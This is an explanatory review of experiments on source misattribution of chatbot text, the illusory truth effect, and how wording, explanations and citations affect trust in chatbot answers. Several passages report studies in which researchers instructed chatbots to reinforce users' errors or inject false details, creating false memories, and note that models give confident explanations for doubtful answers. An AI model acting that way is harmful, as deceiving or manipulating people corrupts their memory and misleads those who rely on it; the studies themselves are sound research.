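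Comparing courts with different rules could provide a better test. In May 2026 the Florida Supreme Court began requiring filers to verify that the authorities they cite exist and are accurately cited, whereas the Fifth Circuit considered a special rule on AI in 2024 and decided against it. Researchers could randomly sample filings from similar courts with and without such a requirement, before and after it began, and look up every citation. They would also need to read the cited passages to catch false quotations.

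## Experiments on remembering what the AI wrote

The lawyer in *State v. Smith* and the Wiki Education students who denied that AI had written their text may have been sincere but wrong, because people easily misremember where a sentence came from. Psychologists have studied this mistake for decades, and a few teams have run experiments in which a chatbot is one of the possible sources.

### How people infer where a memory came from

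Source monitoring is the mental process of working out where a remembered idea or sentence came from. The psychologist Marcia Johnson and her colleagues set out the main theory of how it works, the source monitoring framework, in 1993. As Johnson and Mitchell explain in *Source Monitoring*, a memory usually has no label that records its origin. People infer the origin from the memory's sensory detail, its time and place, and any traces of their own mental effort. Memories of things a person saw usually have more sensory detail and fewer traces of effort than memories of things they imagined.

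These differences are only tendencies, so people make mistakes. In a 1970s experiment, people heard that a man had dropped a delicate glass pitcher, and many later remembered hearing that he broke it, a conclusion they had drawn themselves.

People usually judge quickly where a memory came from, though they take more care when a mistake would be serious. They make more mistakes when two sources are similar, or when they were distracted as the memory formed. When a memory has few distinctive details, people may go by how familiar it feels, or treat it as general knowledge.

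Editing a chatbot's text removes many of the details that would identify its source. If a contributor pastes a chatbot's sentence about a textile mill into a draft, shortens it and changes two words, it sits in the same window and typeface as the contributor's own sentences and reads much like them. People also recognise their own work partly by the effort they remember putting into it, and the contributor has put some effort into this sentence. A week later, they may remember working on it and wrongly conclude that they wrote it.

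People made this mistake with one another's ideas before chatbots existed. In *Elaboration inflation* (2006), Stark and Perfect had participants think up unusual uses for things, then imagine some of the ideas and improve others. A week later, participants often claimed another person's idea as their own if they had improved it, but not if they had only imagined it. In the three experiments in *Contexts of Cryptomnesia*, similarity between sources, distraction and the setting of the memory test all affected how readily people mistook someone else's answer for their own. *Claiming hidden memories as one’s own ideas* (2013), a review of two decades of this research, found the source monitoring framework the most plausible explanation.

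### A memory test after one week

In *The AI Memory Gap*, Zindulka, Goller and colleagues (2026) ran the most direct test with a chatbot. They recruited 184 adults in the United States and Britain, who each worked on eight problems, such as how to reduce plastic pollution in the oceans. For each problem, participants gave five ideas of one to three words, then wrote one sentence about each. They produced half of the ideas alone and half with a chatbot running GPT-4.1 mini, and divided the sentences the same way. Everyone worked in all four combinations of human and AI ideas and sentences (a 2×2 within-subjects design), so the researchers could compare each person's memory across them.

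The software kept AI-assisted work separate from solo work. For an AI-assisted idea, participants could paste the chatbot's words and delete some of them, but could not type their own. When they worked alone, the software locked the chatbot and disabled pasting.

About a week later, participants saw their 40 sentences mixed with 20 new ones. They said whether they remembered working on each sentence and, if so, whether they had come up with the idea and written the text alone or with AI. Fewer than 10% had guessed that the session would be about remembering earlier ideas, so few probably kept notes.

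| Source of the idea | Source of the sentence | Correct about the idea | Correct about the sentence | Confidence about the idea (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participant | Participant | 92.4% | 91.5% | 85.2 |
| AI | Participant | 37.7% | 79.0% | 80.0 |
| Participant | AI | 64.0% | 80.0% | 80.3 |
| AI | AI | 79.3% | 89.2% | 78.9 |

Zindulka and colleagues report the results as odds, the number of right answers for each wrong one. When participants had done everything themselves, they correctly remembered who had supplied the idea 92.4% of the time, which gives odds of 92.4/7.6, or about 12.2. When AI had supplied the idea and the participant had written the sentence, the odds were 95% lower, at about 0.61. That corresponds to an accuracy of 0.61/1.61, or 38%, a drop of about 55 percentage points. When the participant had supplied the idea and AI had written the sentence, the odds were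 86% lower, at about 1.7, which corresponds to 63% (the table's 64.0% differs because of rounding).

When participants had written a sentence about one of the chatbot's ideas, they claimed the idea as their own 62% of the time. Random guessing would have been wrong only half the time. This result is to be expected from Stark and Perfect's experiment, since writing a sentence about an idea is a way of developing it.

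Participants had little sense of how often they were wrong. Their average confidence about AI ideas they had put into their own words was only five points lower than for all-human work, and they were no more confident when they were right than when they were wrong. At the end, they overestimated their overall accuracy by 12% for ideas and 6% for sentences. These percentages are relative, so a typical participant who got 40 of the 60 items right would have estimated about 45 for ideas and 42 for sentences.

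Many participants also remembered work they had never done. They said they had worked on 39% of the new sentences about problems they knew from the first session, and 18% of those about unfamiliar problems. One of the new sentences proposed genetically modified kelp with an invented brand name. A familiar subject can apparently be enough to make people feel that a text is their own work.

It is less clear that participants had forgotten where the ideas came from. The test showed them only the finished sentences, and 58% said that features such as tone, grammar or length could help them decide. Someone who judged an idea's source by the style of the sentence would be right when the idea and the sentence had the same source and wrong when they did not, which is roughly the pattern in the table. Zindulka and colleagues reply that participants identified the source of sentences far more accurately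 than people who try to recognise AI text from the writing alone, who are right 50–55% of the time. This is good evidence that participants remembered something about the sentences, but it does not show how they decided where the ideas came from.

The question may also have confused people. One participant turned the chatbot's phrase "Resilient Infrastructure" into a sentence about buildings and roads that withstand floods, storms and heatwaves. That person could reasonably feel that much of the "underlying idea" was theirs. Showing participants the original keywords would help separate forgetting from these other explanations.

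A further analysis estimated that participants remembered the source of 39% of the ideas and 62% of the sentences they recognised, and guessed the rest. When they guessed, they claimed ideas as their own 57% of the time and credited sentences to AI 60% of the time. Honest forgetting is therefore more plausible when someone denies that a chatbot suggested a point than when they deny that it wrote the words.

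When AI had supplied both the idea and the sentence, participants claimed the sentence as their own about 11% of the time. If Wiki Education's students forgot at the same rate, roughly one in nine of those who had pasted a chatbot's text would sincerely deny it. The true share is probably lower, because pasting a whole article is harder to forget than pasting one sentence.

### Labels that readers overlook or forget

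Readers who don't notice a text's source can't remember it later. In *Perceptions of AI-generated informational texts and effects of the source*, König, Podszun and colleagues (2026) gave 774 German adults a short text about diets, supplements or snacks. ChatGPT had written all the texts, but only 383 participants saw a note saying so, immediately below the text. Participants rated the text, drafted a WhatsApp message about it to a friend, and then answered whether the text had said who wrote it.

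Of those shown the note, 58.5% answered that it had not. Only 135 of the 383, or 35%, correctly named ChatGPT or AI as the author. The question came in the same session, so the results cannot show whether people forgot the note or never read it. Many may have stopped at the end of the text, and paid survey panelists may read less carefully than someone who wants the information. Participants with more education or more knowledge of nutrition were more likely to name AI.

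Of the 569 participants who wrote a usable message to a friend, only 17 mentioned AI. About half had seen no note and had little reason to mention it, but even if all 17 had seen the note, they would be only about 6% of the people who had. A label can therefore disappear the first time someone retells a text. Korean Wikipedia's automatic tags for AI translations don't depend on anyone's memory, but they are lost when a reader repeats a claim elsewhere.

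Forgetting a label does harm only if the label would have changed what the reader did. In this experiment, texts with the note scored 5.21 out of 7 for trustworthiness and texts without it 5.38, a difference small enough to be chance. Participants who noticed the note were somewhat less willing to share the text than those who missed it, but they also tended to be better educated, which might explain the difference. All the texts were accurate, so the experiment cannot show whether a remembered label would help someone stop an error.

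### False memories after talking to a chatbot

Earlier experiments tested whether a chatbot could change what people remember about an event or a text. Chan, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), in *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories*, showed 200 people a silent security video of an armed robbery. One group went straight to the memory test. The others first answered 25 questions, five of which contained a false detail. One question implied that the robbers had come by car, although they had arrived on foot.

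Some participants answered these questions in an online form, and others answered a scripted chatbot. A third group talked to a chatbot based on a language model, which the researchers had told to agree with each answer and reinforce it. If a participant accepted the car, this chatbot praised their attention and added that the camera had probably filmed it. The table gives the share of the five false details that participants later remembered as real.

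| Before the memory test | Same day | One week later |
|---|---|---|
| No questions | 10.8% | 20.4% |
| Online form | 21.6% | 29.2% |
| Chatbot with a fixed script | 26.8% | 28.4% |
| Chatbot based on a language model | 36.4% | 36.8% |

The paper emphasises that the language model produced over three times as many false memories as no questioning. Much of that difference comes from the leading questions, which the researchers wrote. The scripted chatbot asked the same questions, so the effect of the language model's replies is the difference between the two chatbots, about 10 percentage points on the day and 8 a week later. The gap between the language model and no questioning narrowed from about 26 points to 16 over that week, because people who had answered no questions made more errors by the end of it.

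Some participants may have gone along with the chatbot without changing their memory. In *The misinformation effect*, Wiechert, Verschueren and colleagues (2026) repeated a classic 1978 experiment that involved no chatbot. Participants watched a video of a car accident and later read another witness's statement. For some, the statement misdescribed a traffic sign, and they remembered the correct sign less often than the others. The effect shrank, but did not disappear, when participants had four answers to choose from and could bet points on how sure they were. Wiechert and colleagues conclude that people partly report what they think the researchers expect. Chan and colleagues introduced their chatbot as belonging to the police, and it told participants that their wrong answers were correct, so the pressure to go along may well have been stronger in their experiment.

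A follow-up by much the same team tested a mistake closer to those found in reference works. In *Slip Through the Chat*, Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues (2025) had 180 people read an article. Some then read an AI summary of it or discussed it with a chatbot, and in half of these groups the AI mixed in false details. Participants then said which points had appeared in the article. Those who had talked to the misleading chatbot falsely remembered the most points and correctly remembered the fewest, according to Hedrih (2026), in *Conversational AI can increase false memory formation by injecting slight misinformation*. A Wikipedia editor with such a false memory could cite the article for a claim it doesn't contain, which Wikipedia calls a failed verification.

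The evidence on summaries is weaker. According to the paper's abstract, misleading summaries also increased false memories, but Hedrih reports that the increase was small enough to be due to chance. With 36 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect. The effect of summaries matters because many contributors probably read a chatbot's summary of a source without discussing the source with the chatbot.

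In both experiments, the researchers instructed the model to mislead people or reinforce their mistakes. An ordinary chatbot makes false statements less often, so these percentages do not predict how often its users will form false memories. No independent team seems to have repeated either experiment with a chatbot.

### Where forgetting could matter for reference works

Zindulka and colleagues tested how well people remembered who wrote what, but they used problems with no single right answer, so the results cannot show whether people check a claim less carefully when they think it is their own. A contributor may remember that ChatGPT wrote a paragraph and still believe it. To test whether memory of authorship affects how many errors people pass on, researchers could give people chatbot answers with a few false facts, ask them to write a short encyclopedia article either at once or a week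 later, and compare how many of the false facts they included and where they thought each one came from.

When people paste and submit AI text quickly, misplaced trust or a failure to check is a much more likely explanation for errors than forgetting that an AI wrote it. A translator who publishes a chatbot's paragraph the same afternoon has had little time to forget its source, and Steven Schwartz knew that the cases he cited in *Mata v. Avianca* had come from ChatGPT.

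Memory could matter more in scientific papers, because researchers may return to the same draft for months. They might recheck the sentences and references a chatbot suggested but skip those they believe came from their own reading. Zindulka and colleagues suggest that people may trust a document too much if they mistake AI text for their own, though they did not test this. The researchers who published the dental paper with a garbled citation said they had checked every reference ChatGPT helped them find. If they had forgotten that one reference came from ChatGPT, that check would have missed it, but nothing they said confirms this.

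Forgetting also makes disclosure less reliable. Journals and courts sometimes ask authors and lawyers where they used AI, and the question may come months after the writing. After only a week, participants in the memory experiment wrongly claimed as their own most of the AI ideas they had put into their own words, so a false declaration does not prove dishonesty. It is not strong evidence of forgetting either, because Zindulka and colleagues cite research by Draxler and colleagues in which people who felt little ownership of AI-generated text still did not name AI as its author. A saved chat history or a series of dated drafts would settle many of these cases more reliably than memory. Wiki Education's automatic emails also help because they reach students while the writing is still recent.

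Third, people may absorb a false claim from a chatbot and later recall it as background knowledge. Suppose someone asks a chatbot about local history out of curiosity and reads that a mill employed 140 people. A month later they add the figure to a Wikipedia article from memory, then look for a book that seems likely to support it. The source monitoring framework makes this plausible, since a memory with few details can pass for general knowledge. *A Scoping Review of the Negative Effects of Digital Technology on Cognition* (2026) also reports that people who rely on external systems may credit the information they receive to their own competence. Seeing the claim more than once may also make it seem truer.

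The closest evidence for this is again the result for AI ideas in participants' own words. But people wouldn't think they had invented a fact, such as the size of a mill's workforce. They would have to credit it to a book or a teacher, or believe they had always known it, and the experiment didn't offer those answers. Zindulka and colleagues suspect that people remember a chatbot's search results less distinctly than results they found by going from site to site, which would make the mistake more likely, but this is also untested. Wiki Education's audit would probably have missed such errors, because the contributor would have written the sentence without AI help.

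## Experiments on repetition and belief

People tend to judge a repeated statement truer than a new one, which psychologists call the illusory truth effect. Someone who reads in a chatbot's answer that a mill employed 140 people, then sees the same figure on a website, may find it more believable the second time, even if the website copied it from a chatbot.

### The standard experiment

In the original experiment, reported in *Frequency and the conference of referential validity* (Hasher, Goldstein and Toppino, 1977), college students rated how certain they were that each of 60 statements was true or false. They did this in three sessions, two weeks apart. Some statements appeared in every session and the rest only once. All were plausible claims about subjects such as politics, sports and the arts that few students were likely to know. Students became more confident that the repeated statements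 were true, whether the statements were actually true or false. Ratings of the other statements did not change.

In most later experiments, participants first see a set of statements, often while doing an unrelated task, such as rating how interesting each one is. They then see those statements again, mixed with new ones, and rate how true each seems. The effect is the difference between the average ratings of repeated and new statements.

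The usual explanation is processing fluency, or how easy a statement feels to take in. A statement is easier to take in the second time, and people tend to treat that ease as a sign of truth. This is often reasonable. In a *Peer Review File* (2026) on this research, referees point out that statements also feel easy when they are coherent, fit what a person knows or match what others believe. People go wrong because they overlook the source of the ease, which may be only a readable font or an earlier reading.

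Processing fluency is a feeling in the reader, distinct from fluent prose and a confident tone, which are features of the text. Good prose may produce the feeling on a first reading, and a confident tone may persuade people without it. Repetition experiments usually compare ratings of the same kinds of sentences seen once or twice, so they provide little evidence about whether a chatbot's fluent prose or confident tone makes its claims more believable. *The illusory certainty* reports that repetition can also make readers more confident in their own judgments of what is true, but this is different from confidence in the text.

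According to a second theory, repetition strengthens the links in memory between the things a statement mentions. The two theories are compatible, and both can explain why a paraphrase increases belief about as much as an exact repeat.

### How large the effect is

In *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect*, Ye, Attali and colleagues (2026) combined 366 effect sizes from 182 studies with 31,184 participants. They measured the effect as Hedges' g, which is roughly the difference between the average truth ratings of repeated and new statements, divided by the ratings' standard deviation, a measure of how widely they vary.

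Small studies found larger effects than big ones, which can happen when small studies that show no effect stay unpublished. Correcting for this reduced the average effect from 0.57, the figure in Ye and colleagues' supplement, to 0.37 (95% confidence interval 0.30 to 0.44). The correction estimates what a very precise study would find, but it is less reliable when results vary as much as these do.

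An experiment by Vellani, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *The illusory truth effect leads to the spread of misinformation*, can be used to convert these effect sizes into points on a rating scale. They asked 160 people to rate health claims from 1 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true). Repeated claims averaged 60.5 and new ones 56.8. The standard deviation of participants' averages was about 9.5 points, so the 3.7-point difference is an effect of about 0.39. With the same standard deviation, the uncorrected effect of 0.57 would be a difference of about 5.4 points, and the corrected effect of 0.37 would be about 3.5.

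Whether a claim was true affected its rating about nine times as much as repetition did. True claims averaged 75.5 and false ones 41.8. Repetition raised the average for false claims from 39.6 to 44.0, still on the "false" side of the scale. A single repetition could therefore sway someone undecided, but would seldom persuade someone fairly sure that a claim was wrong.

The effect varied widely between studies. The table gives the corrected estimates for the differences that held up best.

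| Condition | Effect (g) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary statements, such as trivia | 0.41 | 0.33 to 0.48 |
| News headlines | 0.17 | 0.01 to 0.34 |
| Participants first read or heard the statements passively | 0.47 | 0.34 to 0.60 |
| Participants first did an unrelated task | 0.42 | 0.34 to 0.50 |
| Participants first judged whether the statements were true | 0.10 | −0.03 to 0.23 |
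| No sign of whether a statement was true | 0.43 | 0.36 to 0.50 |
| A sign at first exposure that a statement was false | −0.18 | −0.33 to −0.03 |

A negative effect means that people judged repeated statements less true than new ones. Studies that showed each statement for more than five seconds found larger effects, but this result weakened when Ye and colleagues changed their assumptions about missing data. The effect did not clearly differ between true and false statements, or between online and in-person studies. The meta-analysis found no steady decline over time, but Henderson's doctoral thesis, which tested the effect at four intervals, found that it shrank as the delay grew to a month.

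When a statement began with words such as "it is unlikely that", the later effect was 0.01 (from ten effect sizes), compared with 0.27 (from five) for statements explicitly labelled "false". With so few effect sizes, the difference could be chance. Stanley, Yang and Marsh, whose study was included in the meta-analysis, concluded that qualifying language does not influence later judgments of truth.

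The meta-analysis covers only a single earlier exposure. *Susceptibility to Influence of Large Language Models* (2023) summarises earlier research in which more exposures strengthened the effect. The effect may eventually reverse, however, if people start to see the repetition as an attempt to persuade them.

### Whether knowledge protects people

Fazio, Brashier and colleagues (2015), in *Knowledge does not protect against illusory truth*, checked what participants knew and found that repetition made statements seem truer even when participants knew better. They called this "knowledge neglect", because participants sometimes relied on how easy a statement felt to process instead of on what they knew. Researchers had long assumed that repetition affects only judgments about things people don't know.

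They also compared two mathematical models of how people decide. In one, people search their memory first and go by ease only if the search fails. In the other, a feeling of ease can settle the matter before they search. Let K be the probability that the search succeeds, F the probability that ease leads to the answer "true", and G the probability of guessing "true" when neither helps. For a false statement, the probability of answering "true" is

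knowledge first: (1 − K) × [F + (1 − F) × G]

ease first: F + (1 − F) × (1 − K) × G.

In an invented case, people nearly always know that the statement is false (K = 0.9) and guess evenly when they guess (G = 0.5). Repetition raises F from 0.2 to 0.4. The share of "true" answers then rises from 6% to 7% if knowledge comes first, but from 24% to 43% if ease comes first. Statements that people firmly know to be false are therefore the best test of the two models.

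The data in 2015 favoured the ease-first model, but *Rethinking Knowledge's Impact on the Illusory Truth Effect* (2025) challenges that conclusion. It shows that different values of F and G in the original knowledge-first model could produce identical predictions, so the data could not determine those values. It also argues that people find it harder to recognise a false statement than to confirm a true one, because the false statement matches their memory less closely. Once both problems were corrected, the two models fitted the older data about equally well. Two new experiments with 324 participants tested conditions where the models' predictions differed, including plainly implausible statements, and the results strongly favoured the knowledge-first model.

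The newer experiments are the better test because they were designed to distinguish between the two models. But even if people consult their knowledge first, this helps only those who have the relevant knowledge. Someone who asks a chatbot how many people worked at a mill in 1887 presumably doesn't know. A referee who specializes in textile history may not know either, although they would probably reject an implausible claim, such as that the mill ran on nuclear power. Chatbot errors about obscure details closely resemble the plausible, little-known claims that Hasher and colleagues chose for their experiment.

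### Source labels and attention to accuracy

In *The illusory-truth effect and its absence under accuracy-focused processing*, Bell, Nadarevic and colleagues (2025) used claims about fictional products to test whether a label identifying an unreliable source weakens the effect. In their first experiment, 527 people read 60 claims. Some had a bright red "Advertising" label, others had a blue "Study" label, and the rest had no label. After about a minute of arithmetic, participants rated the same claims, now without labels, along with 60 new ones.

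Participants rated the repeated claims truer than the new ones, and the labels made no significant difference. Claims labelled as advertising scored very slightly lower than the other repeated claims, but the difference just missed the usual threshold for significance. It also didn't matter whether advertising made up 20% or 60% of the claims. The experiment didn't test labels saying that AI wrote a text, but these might also do little once a reader meets the claim elsewhere without the label.

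A second experiment, with 519 new participants, changed only the instructions for the first phase. Participants now had to judge whether each claim was true as they read it. When they rated a mix of repeated and new claims a few minutes later, they judged both kinds about equally true, probably because they sometimes remembered their first verdict and used it instead of the feeling of ease.

This remedy seems to wear off. Bell and colleagues cite earlier work in which the effect returned after a week, and Ye and colleagues put the limit at about two days. The 1977 experiment fits this pattern, since students judged the truth of every statement at each session but still rated repeated ones higher two weeks later. A contributor who doubts a chatbot's claim on Monday may therefore need to write the doubt down if they won't finish the article until the following week.

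Judging whether a claim is accurate is also different from checking it. The products were fictional, so participants could not find out which claims were right. The instructions stopped them from believing claims more because they were repeated, but could not help them identify false ones. An editor who asks whether the textile-mill sentence is true may still find it plausible, because only the cited pages show that it has no support.

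Prompts to consider accuracy may also help reviewers. Ye and colleagues cite an experiment by Lin and colleagues (2024) in which such prompts protected professional content moderators from the effect of repetition on belief. But general warnings that some statements might be false made no clear difference in the meta-analysis, and neither did paying people for accurate answers in one of the experiments it cites.

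### Sharing and the feeling of having known it all along

Errors reach reference works only if people pass them on, and repetition makes people slightly more willing to share a claim. The 160 participants who rated health claims also rated, from 1 to 100, how much they wanted to share each one with people who might do a similar task the next day. Repeated claims scored 41.0 and new ones 38.8, and the increase was about two points whether the claims were true or false. A second experiment found the same pattern for general knowledge when 100 people imagined running a Twitter account on the subject.

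Vellani and colleagues found that perceived accuracy statistically accounted for the whole effect of repetition on willingness to share. Repeated claims seemed more accurate, and participants were more willing to share claims that seemed accurate. However, the same people gave both ratings in one session, so some may have adjusted one rating to match the other. Participants also reported only whether they intended to share a claim, and none had to put one into an article under their own name.

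Belief may not be the only reason people share repeated claims. Udry and Barber (2024) conclude in *The illusory truth effect* that repetition has effects beyond belief. In an experiment by Effron and Raj, people thought it less unethical to publish or share fake headlines they had already seen. Similarly, a reviewer who has seen the same unsupported claim on several pages might no longer think it worth removing.

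Repetition can also make people think they already knew a claim. *Does repeated information trick us into thinking we knew it all along?* (Kara-Yakoubian, 2024) describes four experiments by Felix Speckmann and Christian Unkelbach. In the first, 194 people read 25 trivia statements, for example that a koala's pouch opens to the rear. They then saw these again with 25 new ones and said which facts they had known before the study. They claimed to have known more of the repeated facts than of the new ones.

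The last experiment used false statements, so participants couldn't have known them as facts. They still claimed to have known the repeated statements more often than the others. When the researchers asked where they had learned each statement, participants could name a book, newspaper, website or another person, say they couldn't remember, or admit they hadn't known it after all, but very few chose the last option.

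Participants could credit a claim to a book they had never read it in, much as someone might later recall a chatbot's false figure as background knowledge. The chatbot memory experiments don't match that case as closely. But participants saw the repeated statements again within the same study, so the results don't show how long the illusion lasts.

### Repetition by chatbots

A limited search of the research found no experiment in which people saw AI-written statements repeated and then rated their truth. The closest study is *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (2024), in which 1,199 people rated 20 statements, received feedback from an AI system and could then revise their ratings. It tested how persuasive the AI's explanations were, so it did not measure the effect of repetition alone.

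A few studies use language models as participants. *Illusory Truth or Mere Exposure?* (2026), for example, repeats statements to models in a simulated social network. Its results concern models, not people, but it notes that most human experiments measure only how true a statement seems, so they can't rule out that repetition raises ratings of many kinds, including how likeable or important the statement seems.

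Within one conversation, a chatbot may make a claim in its first answer, reword it in a summary and include it again in a draft article, which the user then rereads while editing. Rewording should not prevent the effect, and studies that tested people immediately found an average effect of 0.46. But a model that is guessing may contradict itself, as DeepSeek-V3 did when it gave three different dates for Adam Kalai's birthday. Research cited by Ye and colleagues suggests that a repeated statement must keep its meaning for the effect to occur, so contradictory answers should not produce it and might even lead the user to check.

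Repetition may also make a chatbot seem more credible. *Repeating Statements Increases Source Credibility* (2025) reports that people find a source more credible when it makes statements they have seen before. If this applies to chatbots, a user who has already met a few of a model's claims elsewhere might trust its next answer more. That trust would be misplaced if those claims originally came from a model.

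When several models give the same wrong answer, a user may also have a reason to believe it. Agreement between independent sources is good evidence, and the user may assume that the models are independent. But models are often trained on overlapping text, so they can make the same mistake. To separate this mistaken inference from the illusory truth effect, researchers could show participants the same claim from two chatbots and tell half of them that the second chatbot copied the first. If seeing the claim again still increased belief in that half, the increase would be harder to explain as a judgment about the evidence.

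Reading copied pages is the situation most like the laboratory experiments. A reader may see the same false claim on two websites weeks apart, in different words, with no sign that both came from one chatbot. Studies with more than a week between exposures found an average effect of 0.25, or about 2.4 points on the scale for health claims. Non-existent references that other papers cite again could become more believable in the same way, if researchers come to find their titles familiar.

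Most of the errors documented on Wikipedia and in the courts can be explained without repetition. A student who pastes in a chatbot's paragraph, or a lawyer who files its list of cases, may have read each claim only once or not at all. Repetition's effect on belief is more likely to matter after publication, when an error has spread and the next editor, referee or judge has already seen it elsewhere.

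## Experiments on confident wording, length and citations

Several teams have tested features of a chatbot's answer that might lead someone to believe a claim on a first reading, when repetition cannot be the reason. These features include confident wording, long explanations and citations.

### How well people judge a model's answers

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, compared people's confidence in a model's answers with the model's own confidence. The study, published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in January 2025, used 350 multiple-choice questions on school and university subjects for each of GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM2, and 336 trivia questions for GPT-4o mini. On multiple choice, the model's confidence was the probability it assigned to the option it chose. On trivia, the researchers asked the model whether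 its answer was true and used the probability it assigned to "true".

Without seeing these numbers, each of the 301 participants read the model's answers to 40 questions and estimated the chance that each answer was right. In the first experiment, 122 people saw the explanations that the models wrote by default.

The study's first measure, the calibration gap, is the difference between people's calibration error and the model's. To find the error, the researchers sorted the answers into groups by confidence and compared each group's average confidence with the share that were right:

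calibration error = sum over groups of (share of answers in the group) × |average confidence − share right|.

Suppose someone reports 90% confidence in 20 answers, of which 12 are right, and 60% confidence in another 20, of which 10 are right. Their confidence exceeds their accuracy by 30 points in the first group and 10 points in the second. Each group is half of the answers, so the calibration error is 0.5 × 0.30 + 0.5 × 0.10 = 0.20.

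The discrimination gap is the difference between how well people's confidence and models' confidence separate right answers from wrong ones. Discrimination is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer got higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

| Model and measure | Model's own confidence | People, default explanations | People, matched wording |
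|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, calibration error | 0.104 | 0.264 | 0.150 |
| GPT-3.5, discrimination | 0.751 | 0.589 | 0.694 |
| PaLM2, calibration error | 0.154 | 0.291 | 0.225 |
| PaLM2, discrimination | 0.746 | 0.602 | 0.652 |
| GPT-4o mini, calibration error | 0.141 | 0.165 | 0.111 |
| GPT-4o mini, discrimination | 0.781 | 0.593 | 0.689 |

With default explanations, people were only slightly better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones, whichever model they saw. The calibration gap varied more between models, from about 0.16 for GPT-3.5 and 0.14 for PaLM2 to only 0.02 for GPT-4o mini, which was somewhat underconfident.

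People's overconfidence also came partly from the choice of questions. The researchers deliberately included many that the models were unsure about. GPT-4o mini answered 63% of the selected trivia questions correctly, compared with 85% of the full set of 5,000. Someone who expected it to be right 85% of the time would have been correct about the full set but 22 percentage points too high in the experiment.

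Poor discrimination is probably the bigger problem for reference works, because a contributor who can't tell which answers are doubtful has to check them all. Participants who felt knowledgeable about a topic weren't much better at telling. With GPT-3.5, those who rated their knowledge above 50% scored 0.600 for discrimination and the others 0.579, a difference that could easily be chance.

People who spot hallucinations may mostly spot the crude ones and miss subtler errors, such as an invented page reference in a sensible paragraph. In the survey by Ryser and colleagues, 58% of those who had come across hallucinations said they recognised them mainly by their poor content.

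### Longer explanations and surer wording

In the second experiment, Steyvers and colleagues gave 179 new participants altered explanations. Each began with a statement that the model was sure, somewhat sure or not sure of its answer. Some included long reasons (a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model), some included short ones (24 to 34 words), and some included none.

Participants were more confident in answers with surer wording and in answers with longer explanations. The longer explanations did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. Their discrimination between the two was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with no reasons.

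To find out what would happen if the wording matched the model's confidence, the researchers kept only the ratings where it did. For GPT-3.5, they kept "not sure" ratings when the model's confidence was 65% or less, "sure" ratings when it was above 75%, and "somewhat sure" ratings in between. Both gaps were narrower in the selected ratings (last column of the table).

This was a simulation, since no participant used a chatbot that consistently matched its wording to its confidence. The researchers also chose the cut-offs that gave the best results on the same ratings, which overstates how well the method works. Averaged over every pair of cut-offs they tried for GPT-3.5, the calibration error was 0.203 and discrimination was 0.649, both still better than for default explanations.

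Matched wording did not make participants' own answers more accurate. On the multiple-choice questions, they had to pick an answer after seeing the model's, and they picked the same one 82% of the time. When they chose differently, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions. They could sometimes tell that an answer was doubtful but did not know the right one. A Wikipedia contributor in that position can leave the claim out.

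Steyvers and colleagues suggest two reasons, neither of which they tested, why models write confident explanations for answers to which they assign a low probability. Developers train models on people's preferences between answers, and people tend to prefer long, detailed ones. A model also writes one word at a time, so once it has written an answer, it may continue with whatever text best fits that answer.

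### Explanations, links and contradictions

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Vaughan and colleagues measured what people decided after reading an answer. They asked 308 American adults eight factual questions, such as whether more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. An invented chatbot called Theta answered four correctly and four incorrectly. Half of its answers came with an explanation written by ChatGPT, and half with three links found by Perplexity. Participants could open the links but were asked not to search the web themselves.

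| What came with Theta's answer | Agreed when it was right | Agreed when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Links | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Explanation and links | 79.9% | 76.9% |

When answers were shown alone, participants agreed with wrong ones more often than right ones because the researchers had picked questions that most people get wrong. The agreement rates are therefore a poor guide to ordinary use, but the differences within each column are informative. An explanation raised agreement with both right and wrong answers. Links raised agreement with right answers and lowered it with wrong ones, by 10 points without an explanation and 6 with one. Many search chatbots give both an explanation and links, and in that case participants agreed with wrong answers almost as often as when they saw the answer alone.

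Explanations also seemed to satisfy people's curiosity. When Theta was wrong and gave no links, 65.3% of participants wrote a follow-up question after seeing only the answer, compared with 27.6% after also seeing an explanation.

Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves by including information that disproved the answer. The one about Brazil said yes, then put the country's population at 213 million out of 430 million, which is about half. Participants still agreed with 69.7% of these answers, compared with 83.3% of the wrong answers with consistent explanations. The contradictions arose by chance in three questions, so something else about those questions could have contributed to the lower agreement.

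### Who opens the links

Other experiments suggest that citations can make people trust an answer more, whether or not they support it. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025), 303 people asked a chatbot ten questions of their own choice and rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. Some participants saw relevant citations, while others saw random ones taken from earlier participants' questions. Answers without citations averaged 7.73, those with one citation 8.10, and those with five 8.17.

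Ding and colleagues conclude that even random citations raise trust, but their figures support this only weakly. After adjustment for participants' backgrounds, trust was 0.39 points higher with citations than without, but only about 0.13 points higher when the citations were random. The smaller gain could be due to chance, especially as the analysis treated each person's ten ratings as if they came from ten different people. Better evidence comes from *Human Trust in AI Search* (2025), a randomized experiment on a sample representative of the American population. Participants trusted AI search less than traditional search on average, but links and citations significantly increased their trust, even when they were wrong or hallucinated.

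These results are compatible with Kim and colleagues' finding that links reduced agreement with wrong answers. Links made the wrong answers look better in that experiment too. Participants rated the justification for a wrong answer alone at 2.81 out of 7, and for one with links at 3.90. But some participants opened the links and found pages that contradicted Theta. Those pages were real, relevant and mostly accurate, whereas a random citation contains no useful information about the answer.

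In Kim and colleagues' experiment, 189 of the 308 participants never opened a link, and 45 opened at least one every time they could. Ding and colleagues counted a check whenever someone moved the mouse over a citation to see its web address, and they recorded one for only 9.8% of answers with citations. Answers with random citations that people had checked this way scored 7.55, no better than answers with no citations.

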